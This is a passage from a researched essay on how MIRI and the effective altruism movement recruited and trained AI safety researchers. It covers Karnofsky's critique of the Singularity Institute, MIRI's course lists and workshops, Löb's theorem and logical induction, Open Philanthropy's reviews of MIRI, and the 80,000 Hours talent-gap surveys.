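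Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule later tested part of this in *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), which follows olympiad contestants into their careers. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with about 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications and 4.5 per cent more citations. A ten-point lead would correspond to only about 30 per cent more publications, so contest rank is a poor reason to prefer one strong contestant to another. Contestants from poorer countries also published less than those from richer countries with the same scores, so opportunity matters too.

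Commenters disagreed about whether Friendly AI needed that kind of mathematician. One thought it needed inventors, and pointed out that the Wright brothers used a wind tunnel and little mathematics. Others cited Alan Turing and John von Neumann in reply, and argued that a team without mathematicians might fail to recognise a result it needed. Muehlhauser's scheme had no place for average mathematicians, and a young mathematician objected to that standard. This person wrote that new theories need a few people with creative ideas and many who can understand and develop them, so it might be much cheaper to hire more average mathematicians who met the other criteria.

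More olympiad talent may have been available to recruit than the Institute's critics supposed. One commenter warned that companies already competed for medallists. A gold medallist replied that in twenty years nobody had called or emailed to offer a project, but a silver medallist in the informatics olympiad had heard from many technology and finance firms.

### Philosophers, commitment and secrecy

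One reader thought the plan amounted to putting a single philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, in a team of mathematicians, and asked who would catch his mistakes. The reader thought the Institute should not build the team if it could not find a second such thinker. Another argued that studying mathematics can make someone with philosophical talent a better philosopher, but that someone without that talent will only become a mathematician. The Institute had no philosophy contest from which to recruit, which may partly explain why the plan paid less attention to philosophers. But the Institute's own account of the problem made philosophical errors especially dangerous, because if the team misunderstood what "good for humanity" means, a flawless proof would only guarantee that the AI pursued the wrong goal.

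Commitment was harder to reconcile with rationality. The reader who had asked about Yudkowsky's mistakes expected a highly rational person to think AI risk was probably the best thing to work on, but to be quite unsure and ready to change their mind. Such a person would also be unsure about morality and might not seem especially altruistic. Someone replied that a person torn between selfishness and altruism should still lean towards altruism, because people can often help others a great deal while giving up little themselves. A harsher critic wanted people committed to finding the truth, even if it meant concluding that the Institute had been wrong about AI.

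Muehlhauser's third step selected people who became committed after the Institute had trained them. Those who found a flaw in the arguments would tend to drop out at that point, and some of them might have been the best able to catch a mistake. Muehlhauser could have answered that a person can be committed to preventing a catastrophe and still doubt every proposed method, but that would not address the loss of people who doubted the arguments themselves.

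The commitment criterion was largely a security measure, since Muehlhauser worried about what a departing researcher would know. The Institute had told Karnofsky in 2011 that publishing ideas of general use in building AI could work directly against its mission. Secrecy made recruiting harder, because mathematicians choosing where to work want to see results. One commenter on the team plan imagined the Institute telling a donor that it had found no researchers it could trust, so it had trained high-school students, and that their progress was secret. Another thought that a former team member at Google might be useful, because that person could warn each side about the other's mistakes. A third argued that if safety depended on half a dozen people keeping a secret perfectly, the Institute should not, by its own standards, be building an AI at all.

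Several readers suggested a compromise in which the Institute would publish the safer problems, pay outsiders to work on them, and invite whoever did best to join the sensitive work. The Institute could then have tested candidates' ability instead of guessing at it, and many candidates could have taken the test without first agreeing with the Institute about AI. Muehlhauser already had a list of open problems in mind, but in June 2012 he put it among the things the Institute could do with sufficient funding. In Open Philanthropy's October 2013 transcript, Yudkowsky was still planning to describe those problems as his next task, perhaps first on Facebook. A 20-year-old mathematics student had asked under *Reaching young math/compsci talent* how to tell whether he could be a researcher and which textbooks to read. Muehlhauser gave him an email address and a link to a few suggestions.

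### Karnofsky's critique

In 2010, Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that he did not see the Institute as a strong opportunity for a donor to do good, though he was open to changing his mind (GiveWell, 2010). On 11 May 2012, less than four weeks before Muehlhauser published the team plan, he explained at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend it (Karnofsky, 2012).

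Karnofsky's first objection was to the goal. Even if the Institute built a powerful AI, had what it considered an airtight argument that the AI was Friendly, and got a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world to check that argument, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and that by the Institute's own reasoning a small error would be enough to cause disaster.

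Karnofsky also thought it would be safer to build AI as a tool than as an agent. A tool such as Google Maps calculates which route scores best and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent works out the best action and then carries it out. He argued that a very intelligent tool could explain its reasoning and help people solve the problem of Friendliness, making earlier work on it unnecessary. His third objection was that the Institute's scenario required too many specific things to be true. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had raised a similar doubt when he joined Karnofsky and Tallinn's recorded call.

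*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* reproduces the part of his critique most relevant to recruitment. Karnofsky saw few impressive achievements or endorsements, and no sign that the staff were as unusually rational as they seemed to believe. He suspected that this belief made them too selective, hiring and listening to people who shared their assumptions. They seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. In 2009 the Institute had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's budget. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for later grants rather than support an organisation merely because no other was doing the work.

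Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and responded, in a comment Karnofsky included in the post, that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong in ways the Institute had never clearly explained. In the comments under the post, Muehlhauser wrote that he had no management experience and had solved most problems by reading what experts advised, asking people who had solved the same problem, and following their advice. When he first telephoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded.

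In his full reply that July, Muehlhauser defended the case for a team. He agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard, but denied that building tools would avoid the problem. Even if six careful projects built only tools, he argued, a seventh could build an agent because agents are more useful. Checking that a powerful tool was safe would also require the same experts. In answer to the third objection, he said that part of the team's job would be to judge which research was likely to stay relevant as AI changed, rather than blindly develop one theory.

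Muehlhauser and Karnofsky have each been partly right about the technology. Companies now build agents on a large scale, as Muehlhauser expected. But they build them from neural networks that learn their behaviour in training, not from a goal that programmers wrote as a formula. This supports Karnofsky's doubt about theories devised so far ahead of the technology.

To explain the gap between the Institute's goals and its activities, Muehlhauser said that it had concentrated on building a movement because, until very recently, it could not seriously begin to form a Friendly AI team. He said a team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough able people who cared about AI risk, and both had to come from the movement. In 2011 the Institute had told Karnofsky that it did not yet need more money. The two statements are compatible if a lack of money would hold the Institute back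 only once it had found the people.

Karnofsky's criticism implied a different shortage, that of good management. A badly managed organisation gains little from more recruits, and able candidates have reason to avoid it. He answered in September that the broader the Institute's mission, the more confidence a donor needed in the team as a whole, and that the essays, the Harry Potter novel and the Summit did not give him enough. By October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, Muehlhauser was running small pilot projects to learn which kinds of outreach and research worked, and contacting technical people who might come to a workshop.

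## 2013 to 2020: MIRI's curriculum and workshops, and what came of them

In early 2013 MIRI decided it had done enough outreach and would concentrate on Friendly AI research. It ended that year with five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser describes the task as creating a research institute and a research field at the same time. MIRI published a list of subjects to study, invited promising people to workshops, and hired a few of those who did well.

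### The course list and the research guide

Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, recommended 22 subjects in *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013), with matching courses at four universities and textbooks for people studying alone. He had once assumed that Friendly AI was mostly a programming problem, but now thought it was mostly a mathematical one, because nobody had worked out the theory of how a system can reason about itself or how it should make decisions. MIRI therefore wanted mathematicians more than programmers at that stage. A colleague added in the comments that most of the open problems were still philosophy, and that researchers had to restate them as mathematics and then solve them, as Claude Shannon had done with the concept of information.

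About a third of the list covered logic and closely related subjects, because an AI that rewrites itself has to reason about its own reasoning, and Kurt Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself. Helm included probability because an AI has to act on uncertain information. He recommended functional programming, a style that avoids hidden side effects, because computers can check such programs more easily. The list included cognitive science because the human mind was the only general intelligence available to study. Deep learning, the method behind the leading AI systems of 2026, appeared only in a closing line of further topics, alongside game theory and decision theory.

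In late 2014 a shorter guide by Nate Soares replaced Helm's list on MIRI's site. Soares had used the list to prepare for the work. In the discussion of *MIRI Research Guide*, a reader compared the two and noted that the new one omitted functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing, parallel computing and machine learning. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares tells students to learn the basics of set theory, computability, logic and probability, then choose one topic and follow its papers until they can contribute. He warns them not to grind through material for its own sake.

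Most of the topics belong to agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on how an ideal agent would reason, decide and modify itself. Soares accepts that engineers often build things that work before anyone understands why. He considers this imprudent for a system that might become superintelligent, so he wants the theory first. The current version of the guide again recommends an introductory machine-learning course, for students interested in the second research agenda, which MIRI added in 2016.

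### An agent that builds its successor

One of Soares's topics is "Vingean reflection", which he names after Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that nobody can in general predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do. An AI that designs a smarter successor therefore has to trust it without knowing its future actions. MIRI studied this problem with imaginary agents that prove theorems.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, using a formal theory *T*, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. It wants to build a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Write S(a) for "action *a* is safe" and □S(a) for "*T* proves that *a* is safe". The successor will take only actions for which □S(a) holds. To approve the successor without checking its actions one by one, the first agent has to prove, for every action *a*,

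□S(a) → S(a).

This formula means that whatever *T* proves safe is safe. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if *T* proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then *T* also proves φ itself. So the first agent can prove the formula only for actions that *T* can already prove safe, and it has to do its successor's work in advance. If *T* could prove the formula for every statement, including "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1.

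One workaround is to give the first agent a stronger theory, consisting of *T* plus an axiom that *T* is sound. It can then approve a successor that uses *T*, but that successor can only approve a third agent with a theory weaker than *T*. With ten layers of such axioms, the agents can safely build ten generations and then have to stop. Too much trust also causes problems. In Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox", an agent has to press a button at some point, but leaves it to its successors because it can prove that one of them will press it. Each successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

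A student needs first-order logic to write the formula and follow Löb's proof. Computability theory explains how a statement about numbers can describe a program that searches for proofs, and it includes the self-reference technique Löb used. The student needs more advanced logic to compare theories of different strength, including the infinite sequences of theories that MIRI's researchers used in a partial solution. Probability is needed because a real agent could rarely prove that anything is safe, and decision theory because the agent must work out what would happen if it took actions that it will not take. Hardly any of this requires numerical analysis or quantum computing, so Soares had good reason to shorten the list.

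### Workshops and local groups

MIRI (2013) traces the workshops to an experiment in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, spent a week on logic and self-reference. They found a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without producing the usual paradoxes. Other researchers later showed that the system was unsound, but the week encouraged MIRI to hold five more workshops in 2013.

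| Workshop | Length | Participants | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, Berkeley | 3 weeks | 12, five of them throughout | Many problems at once, including how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate |
| July, Berkeley | 1 week | 8 | A proof that one way of learning mathematical truths from examples can give true statements a probability of zero |
| September, Berkeley | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory |
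| November, Oxford | 1 week | 11 | Agents that reason about themselves |
| December, Berkeley | 1 week | 13 | Seven short technical reports |

The participants wrote the December reports during the workshop or just after it. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* describes this as an experiment, tried because earlier results had taken a long time to appear even as drafts.

From June to December 2013, MIRI received 227 serious applications and processed 180 of them. It judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of these attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 were people MIRI had barely known or not known at all, so it found roughly a dozen new researchers through applications. Thirty-five people attended workshops over the whole year. Fifteen of them had doctorates, mostly in mathematics, but only three held university posts at assistant professor level or above.

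MIRI expected to hire two of the 35 in early 2014: Benja Fallenstein, who had attended four workshops, and Soares. Muehlhauser thought MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its previous years together, but that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013. The workshops produced less independent research than Muehlhauser had hoped. He wanted more experienced participants, who would know related results and how to write for journals. The top researchers he talked to complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth reading.

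Later workshops were shorter. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists six introductory ones in 2015, each three days long with about ten people. The first, in May, included five people from outside MIRI. Two of them, Scott Garrabrant (then at UCLA) and Sam Eisenstat (then at Twitter), later joined MIRI's staff. From 2016 MIRI also held workshops on machine learning.

Eisenstat had started before that workshop. MIRI encouraged people to organise their own study days under the name MIRIx, modelled on TEDx, and he ran one in February 2015. He reported in *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) that four people spent the day on three papers about uncertainty in mathematics, mostly on one of them. They needed some knowledge of five fields to follow it, and first-order logic seemed the most important one to learn. Such a day was an easy way for people to find out whether they liked the subject, and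 MIRI did not have to select anyone or supply a teacher. But Eisenstat could already lead the group, so his later career is weak evidence of what the other members gained.

In the summer of 2015 CFAR, the rationality-training centre, ran a Summer Fellows programme with MIRI. It lasted about three weeks, much longer than the introductory workshops, and combined CFAR's lessons on thinking with work on AI safety. A few years later the two organisations offered a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, each lasting a few days. By March 2019 Soares's guide directed people with a computing background to these workshops and to engineering jobs at MIRI, and said they needed no prior knowledge of MIRI's research. MIRI was now recruiting programmers, whom Helm's colleague had said in 2013 it did not need.

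### Nate Soares

Soares was a software engineer at Google in 2013. He had already decided that he wanted to save the world, as he recounts in *On saving the world*, and he set out to learn enough mathematics to help MIRI. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, he estimates that he studied for slightly under 500 hours, mostly at 30 to 40 hours a week, without seriously affecting his job or social life. At that rate, 500 hours takes about fourteen weeks.

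Soares attended the December workshop and checked his understanding against that of the other participants. Muehlhauser wrote that Soares could not have attended without first studying several of the textbooks on the course list. Soares wrote one of the seven reports listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). It described a formal system, which he later called "hackish", that avoided a defect in one of Fallenstein's partial solutions to the successor problem. MIRI hired him in 2014, and he became executive director on 1 June 2015, less than eighteen months after his first workshop. Ten days later, he answered questions about MIRI's plans on the EA Forum. He is now MIRI's president, according to Hachette Book Group's *Nate Soares*.

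Soares's case shows that a good programmer could reach the edge of this subject in a few months, alone and in his spare time, using a free list of books. Yudkowsky had expected a person to need ten years, but he was talking about outstanding work, and Soares's first report was a small repair to somebody else's idea. It is also easier to reach the edge of a subject that only a few dozen people have worked on.

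One case cannot show how often the method works. About a dozen people contacted MIRI about the course list in 2013, and many more read it. If Soares was the only one to succeed, the success rate was about 8 per cent if 12 people tried, but less than 0.1 per cent if 1,200 did. His case also does not show how much the list contributed. Someone willing to study 35 hours a week on top of a job might well have found the right books anyway. Soares attributes part of his success to signalling his competence and drive to the right people, which the textbooks do not teach.

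Soares's promotion also shows that MIRI needed a leader at least as much as another mathematician. Muehlhauser had concluded from MIRI's experience in 2013 that an institute should keep administrative work away from its researchers, because managers were easier to find. Two years later, MIRI gave its top management job to Soares, one of the two Friendly AI researchers it had hired from the 2013 workshops, though he continued to do research.

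### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research to decide how much money to give it. MIRI chose five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered especially good, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether one more researcher would do valuable work, whereas most evaluations judge an organisation's average output. This makes the review unusually relevant to whether people were the bottleneck.

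Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also reviewed papers. The fifth result was unpublished, so MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

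They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and, less confidently, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research they might fund. Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though one paper, on a theorem-proving program that reasons about itself, impressed its outside reviewer. The advisers compared the total output with what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Seven people, some of them based at universities, had written the four papers, which implies a low output per person, although the sample left out their other work from that time.

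Open Philanthropy, MIRI's main prospective funder, had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead. MIRI had suitable uses for more money, but Open Philanthropy was not convinced that additional researchers on this agenda would achieve much. It still made a grant because it doubted its own judgement, since few people were qualified to assess the work and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic. It also hoped the money would bring more technical people into the field, and it wanted to recognise MIRI's early part in explaining the problem.

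The advisers strongly agreed that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. One reviewer doubted that real agents would work mainly by proving theorems, and if they didn't, the successor problem might never arise. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. But he argued that rough methods that approximate something that fails in principle will probably fail too, and that logic was the best available tool for finding such failures. This is a reason to study self-reference, but it does not show that a theory would be ready in time, or that anyone could apply it to a neural network.

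Before the review, Yudkowsky had written that safety research advances mostly by clarifying problems, and that good solutions would have such simple cores that reviewers would think they could have found them themselves. He may be right, since simple ideas often look obvious afterwards, but this leaves outsiders with no easy way to tell an important one from a trivial one. The reviewers' more specific criticisms are better evidence about the training. One reviewer found gaps in a central proof, which a MIRI researcher later filled in, and thought the paper overlooked existing methods. Another reviewer of the same paper was unsure whether its complicated proof reflected insufficient knowledge of the literature or a real need for a different approach. Soares defended the paper's unusual aims but admitted that its notation was odder than necessary, because "we aren't natives to this subfield".

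### Logical induction

Two of the papers that had not impressed the reviewers proved important in combination. One gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims while respecting the logical relations between them, and the other gave a way to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit of π. Soares wrote that neither was particularly compelling alone, and that MIRI was interested in the incompatibility between the simple methods for the two tasks. Attempts to combine their advantages led to the unpublished fifth result, which Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) then published in *Logical Induction*.

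Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. A real reasoner may know exactly how a program works and still not know what it will output, because it has not had time to run it. In *Logical Induction*, the reasoner's beliefs are prices in a market. A share in a statement φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents on day *n* means

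Pₙ(φ) = 0.5.

The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with limited computing time and limited tolerance for losses can make unbounded profits from these prices. For example, suppose about a tenth of claims that a particular far-off digit of π is 5 turn out to be true. If the reasoner keeps pricing these claims at 20 cents, a trader who sells a share in each will gain about 10 cents a share on average, without end. To prevent this, the reasoner has to learn to price them at about 10 cents until it can calculate the digits.

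Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that many desirable properties follow from this one condition. For example, the reasoner often learns to predict facts before it can prove them, and it comes to trust its own reasoning. This trust is relevant to the successor problem, because an agent that relied only on proof could not fully trust another agent like itself. But these properties hold in the long run, with no useful guarantee about how soon, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had made a similar complaint about the earlier work, saying they wanted to know whether a particular system was behaving reasonably now.

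In 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine-learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. It was still sceptical on balance because of its advisers' arguments, but it now saw a real chance that MIRI's research would prove extremely valuable.

"Logical Induction" has five authors, and at least three of them, Garrabrant, Soares and Andrew Critch, had attended MIRI workshops before joining its staff. This is the best evidence that the workshops led to good research, but it is better evidence for recruitment than for teaching. Critch already had a doctorate in mathematics and had helped to found CFAR, and Garrabrant was already doing mathematical research at UCLA when he came to his first workshop. Garrabrant's advice to students, which Soares later quoted in the guide, was to take the introductory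 course in every branch of mathematics and to learn enough to understand all fixed-point theorems. These theorems prove that certain processes must leave some point unchanged, and the logical-induction algorithm uses one to find prices that the traders cannot exploit.

### Did the training fail, or the research programme?

In 2017 MIRI began a new set of projects, mostly secret, that involved much more hands-on programming than its earlier work. Soares wanted to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the way companies train their systems, by gradually adjusting a neural network. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) he reports that this project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying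 theory was wrong.

A lack of money is an unlikely explanation. MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, about fifteen times what it spent in 2011, and it had received enough that it did not hold a fundraiser that winter. It now had the few million dollars a year that Muehlhauser had once thought a team would need, and what it called a "strong pool of talent". Its leaders still thought that progress had been too slow for the time they expected to have.

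The 2013 curriculum prepared people for agent foundations, so the failure did not test it directly. MIRI continued that research, and in 2020 Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy each published new theories of how agents reason. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally called agent foundations a "slam dunk" and said that its ideas had become basic to later discussions of agency. The same person thought that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. An employee is unlikely to be neutral about MIRI's work. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, written by an outside reviewer, described the work as hard to assess independently but judged that few people outside MIRI would have produced it.

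Several people who went through the training did well on other problems, which is some evidence that the training was not at fault. Evan Hubinger was among the MIRI participants at a workshop for research interns in 2018, and by 2020 he was publishing on the safety of ordinary machine-learning systems and mentoring two newcomers. Jan Leike came to workshops as a student in 2013 and 2015 and later led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic. But both names were picked in hindsight from a long list, and Leike spent less than two weeks at the two workshops. Their success suggests that MIRI was good at finding able people, but it is weak evidence about what MIRI taught them.

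There is some evidence against the training itself. It gave people broad knowledge of logic and probability, but the reviews suggest it did not teach them the habits of an established research field. Open Philanthropy's advisers believed a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. Textbooks and a week of discussion are also a poor way to learn research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without constant guidance.

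But the recruits did not choose MIRI's main directions. Soares and Yudkowsky had both favoured the direction that Soares gave up in 2020, and better-prepared recruits could not have made it work if the theory behind it was wrong. When each researcher's chance of success is close to zero, hiring ten times as many barely changes the result. If the plan was sound but MIRI carried it out badly, better training might have led to success. Outsiders cannot tell whether the theory or the execution was at fault, because MIRI did not publish most of the work.

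By June 2022 MIRI was hiring less and had stopped running the workshops for computer scientists. Soares's guide now referred newcomers to more recent introductions by other people. It referred anyone with further questions to LessWrong or to Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

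## From 2015: the dispute over whether people or money are the limit

While MIRI was recruiting mathematicians, the idea that people were scarcer than money spread from Friendly AI to effective altruism as a whole. Effective altruists had begun by asking where to give money, and many planned to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argued in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) that the movement paid too much attention to money and too little to people.

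### Talent gaps

Todd said a cause is short of a type of worker if adding one paid worker would achieve much more than donating that worker's salary. Suppose a researcher costs $80,000 a year. If an $80,000 donation is enough to hire another one just as good straight away, the donation achieves as much as the researcher would, and there is no gap. So a talent gap in Todd's sense exists only where it is slow or difficult to use money to hire good people.

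AI safety was one of his examples. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had raised large grants but might not find enough talented researchers to fill their posts. He knew of other donors, including billionaires, who wanted to fund safety research but thought too few people could do it. He didn't expect higher salaries to help much, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested.

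He also mentioned the Future of Life Institute's grant round of that year. More than 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million in total, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Todd believed Open Philanthropy's contribution had covered the remaining good proposals, so after that the limit was the number of proposals the reviewers liked. Whether this amounts to a shortage of able people depends on how well the reviewers could judge proposals in such a young field.

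Todd suggested, more tentatively, that the shortage would last because donors have trouble supervising research. If a donor pays computer scientists to study the dangers of AI, and they don't care about those dangers, the donor can't easily tell from day to day whether they are making progress, or even working on the right question. So the donor prefers people who share the donor's values, and soon runs out of them. This resembles Yudkowsky's worry about scientists who relabel their projects to win a grant. But it also means that the size of the shortage depends on whom donors trust, because a donor who trusts only a small circle will find few people to fund, even if many could do the work.

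He advised that fewer people should earn to give and more should gain expertise and work on the problems directly, as researchers, managers or policy specialists. He still recommended earning to give for some people, such as those exceptionally talented at founding technology companies or at quantitative trading. He expected the imbalance to grow because Open Philanthropy planned to increase its grants from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions, and he saw nothing that would increase the number of workers as fast.

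### The surveys of 2017 and 2018

80,000 Hours then tried to measure the shortage. In August 2016 it asked 16 organisations about their hiring needs, and ten wanted generalist researchers, according to its *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017). In the next two years it asked for dollar figures.

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a survey of 38 people, most of whom answered it at a meeting of the movement's leaders in Oakland, California. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports a survey of 37 people, most of them from the following year's meeting. Only five of the 37 came from organisations devoted to AI: MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, AI Impacts and a research centre at Berkeley. The results therefore describe effective altruism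 in general better than AI safety.

In 2018, respondents had to think of a typical recent hire and say how much money they would need to receive that day to make up for that person not working for three years, either for them or for anyone else. The 2017 question was worded slightly differently.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
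| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |
| How much a lack of talent holds you back (0 to 4), average | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| How much a lack of funding holds you back (0 to 4), average | 1.1 | 1.5 |

80,000 Hours described the answers from the two years as very similar, although the senior median had tripled. With about 25 answers spread over a wide range, the median can triple without any real change in opinion.

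In 2017, 80,000 Hours also asked respondents how much more good their organisation could do over three years with twice the money or with twice as many applicants of the same quality. From 18 answers, the medians were 28 per cent for money and 40 per cent for applicants. If applicants had been a strict bottleneck, doubling the money would have added nothing. The answers suggest that both were useful and that applicants were somewhat more useful, which is a much milder claim than the dollar figures seem to support.

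In 2018, eighteen people answered a question about how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person who could get a technical AI safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median answer was $2.5 million.

### What $450,000 for a junior hire means

Suppose the junior hire in the 2018 median was a research assistant earning $60,000 a year. (The salary is invented.) If the assistant stops working, the organisation also saves three years' pay, so the director is treating the lost work as worth

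$450,000 + 3 × $60,000 = $630,000,

or $210,000 a year. This is three and a half times the salary, so by Todd's definition the organisation has a talent gap.

But the director is valuing somebody who has already worked out well. A new person may not, and senior staff have to spend time on finding and training them. Suppose that time is worth $150,000, and that one new hire in three turns out as well as the last one, while the others do work worth only their pay. The expected gain from hiring is then

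⅓ × $450,000 − $150,000 = $0.

This director could honestly say they would refuse $400,000 to give up their most recent research assistant, and still have no reason to advertise for another. 80,000 Hours gave much the same explanation in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018). In the comments, the person who wrote the survey question said that asking about past hires was probably a mistake.

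Dollars are also an unreliable unit for this comparison, because an organisation that cannot think of a good use for more donations will ask for a lot of money before it gives anyone up. If an extra dollar does only a fifth as much good there as elsewhere, the $450,000 is equivalent to $90,000 given elsewhere. 80,000 Hours suspected that respondents had often neglected the option of passing the money on to another organisation.

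The $2.5 million for an AI safety researcher is even harder to interpret, because the question left out how long the person would work. Spread evenly over a 30-year career, it is about $83,000 a year. But respondents to the same survey typically thought one good hire now was worth two who arrived two years later, which implies a discount rate of about 41 per cent a year. At that rate, the first few years account for nearly all the value, and $2.5 million implies work worth about $730,000 a year. 80,000 Hours later warned that respondents had answered quickly, that the previous year's results might have influenced them, and that nobody should change their plans much because of the figures.

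Vipul Naik proposed a simpler explanation for the vacancies, which is that the organisations might not be paying enough, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints*. Directors gave 80,000 Hours various reasons for not raising pay. One said that a 50 per cent rise might improve hiring by about 10 per cent, another that their institution limited what it could pay, and a third that suitable people "just don't really exist". Several worried about fairness to existing staff. If ten people earn the same salary and the employer raises everyone's pay by 10 per cent to attract an eleventh, the extra cost is

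10 × 0.1 + 1.1 = 2.1 old salaries.

For the research assistants above, that is $378,000 over three years, still much less than the $630,000 the median answer implied the work was worth. So if the stated values were right, and a 10 per cent rise would attract one more good person, organisations should have raised pay. Since many did not, either they doubted that higher pay would attract the right people, or they valued the next hire at much less than the last.

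### Twenty applications and no offer

In October 2018, a reader commenting on *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (2018) described an "EA talent paradox" in which organisations in the movement needed talent but many of its members could not get hired. A few months later, someone writing under a pseudonym gave a detailed example in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019).

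The writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. In twelve months the writer applied for 20 positions and received no offers. The writer summed up the movement's message as a plea for people, followed by the explanation that "we meant capable people. Not you." The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and the organisations paid for some of that time in only four cases. The application to FHI's Research Scholars Programme alone took 50 hours and ended after a second work test.

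A rejection rate like this is less surprising than it sounds. According to 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* (2018), a typical hiring process accepts between 1 and 10 per cent of applicants. If every application has an independent 5 per cent chance, the probability of 20 rejections in a row is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

With a 20 per cent chance each time, it would be about 1 per cent. If organisations are desperate for able people, an applicant with top grades should do better than average, so the case is evidence against a general shortage of talent. The writer also knew several people with similar records who had each received at least five rejections.

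It is weaker evidence about AI safety research, because none of the 20 positions was for a technical AI safety researcher. Most were in operations, biosecurity, grantmaking or general research. Another applicant, who described their own year in the comments on *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, had tried to enter AI research. They spent 175 hours studying machine learning, partly to prepare for OpenAI's fellows programme, which rejected them after more than six months. They received three other offers, including one from the FHI programme that had rejected the pseudonymous writer.

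### Specific skills, or people to judge them

In late 2018, 80,000 Hours changed how it described the problem, saying that a field is rarely short of talent in general but is often short of people with particular skills. For AI it listed machine-learning researchers who could do "field-defining work" and understood the risks, people who could run a small non-profit or academic institute, strategy researchers who could bring order to confused questions, and policy experts who could take influential government posts. A brilliant medical graduate might have none of these skills. Posts that require a rarer combination of skills stay open longer, and organisations turn away more applicants for them.

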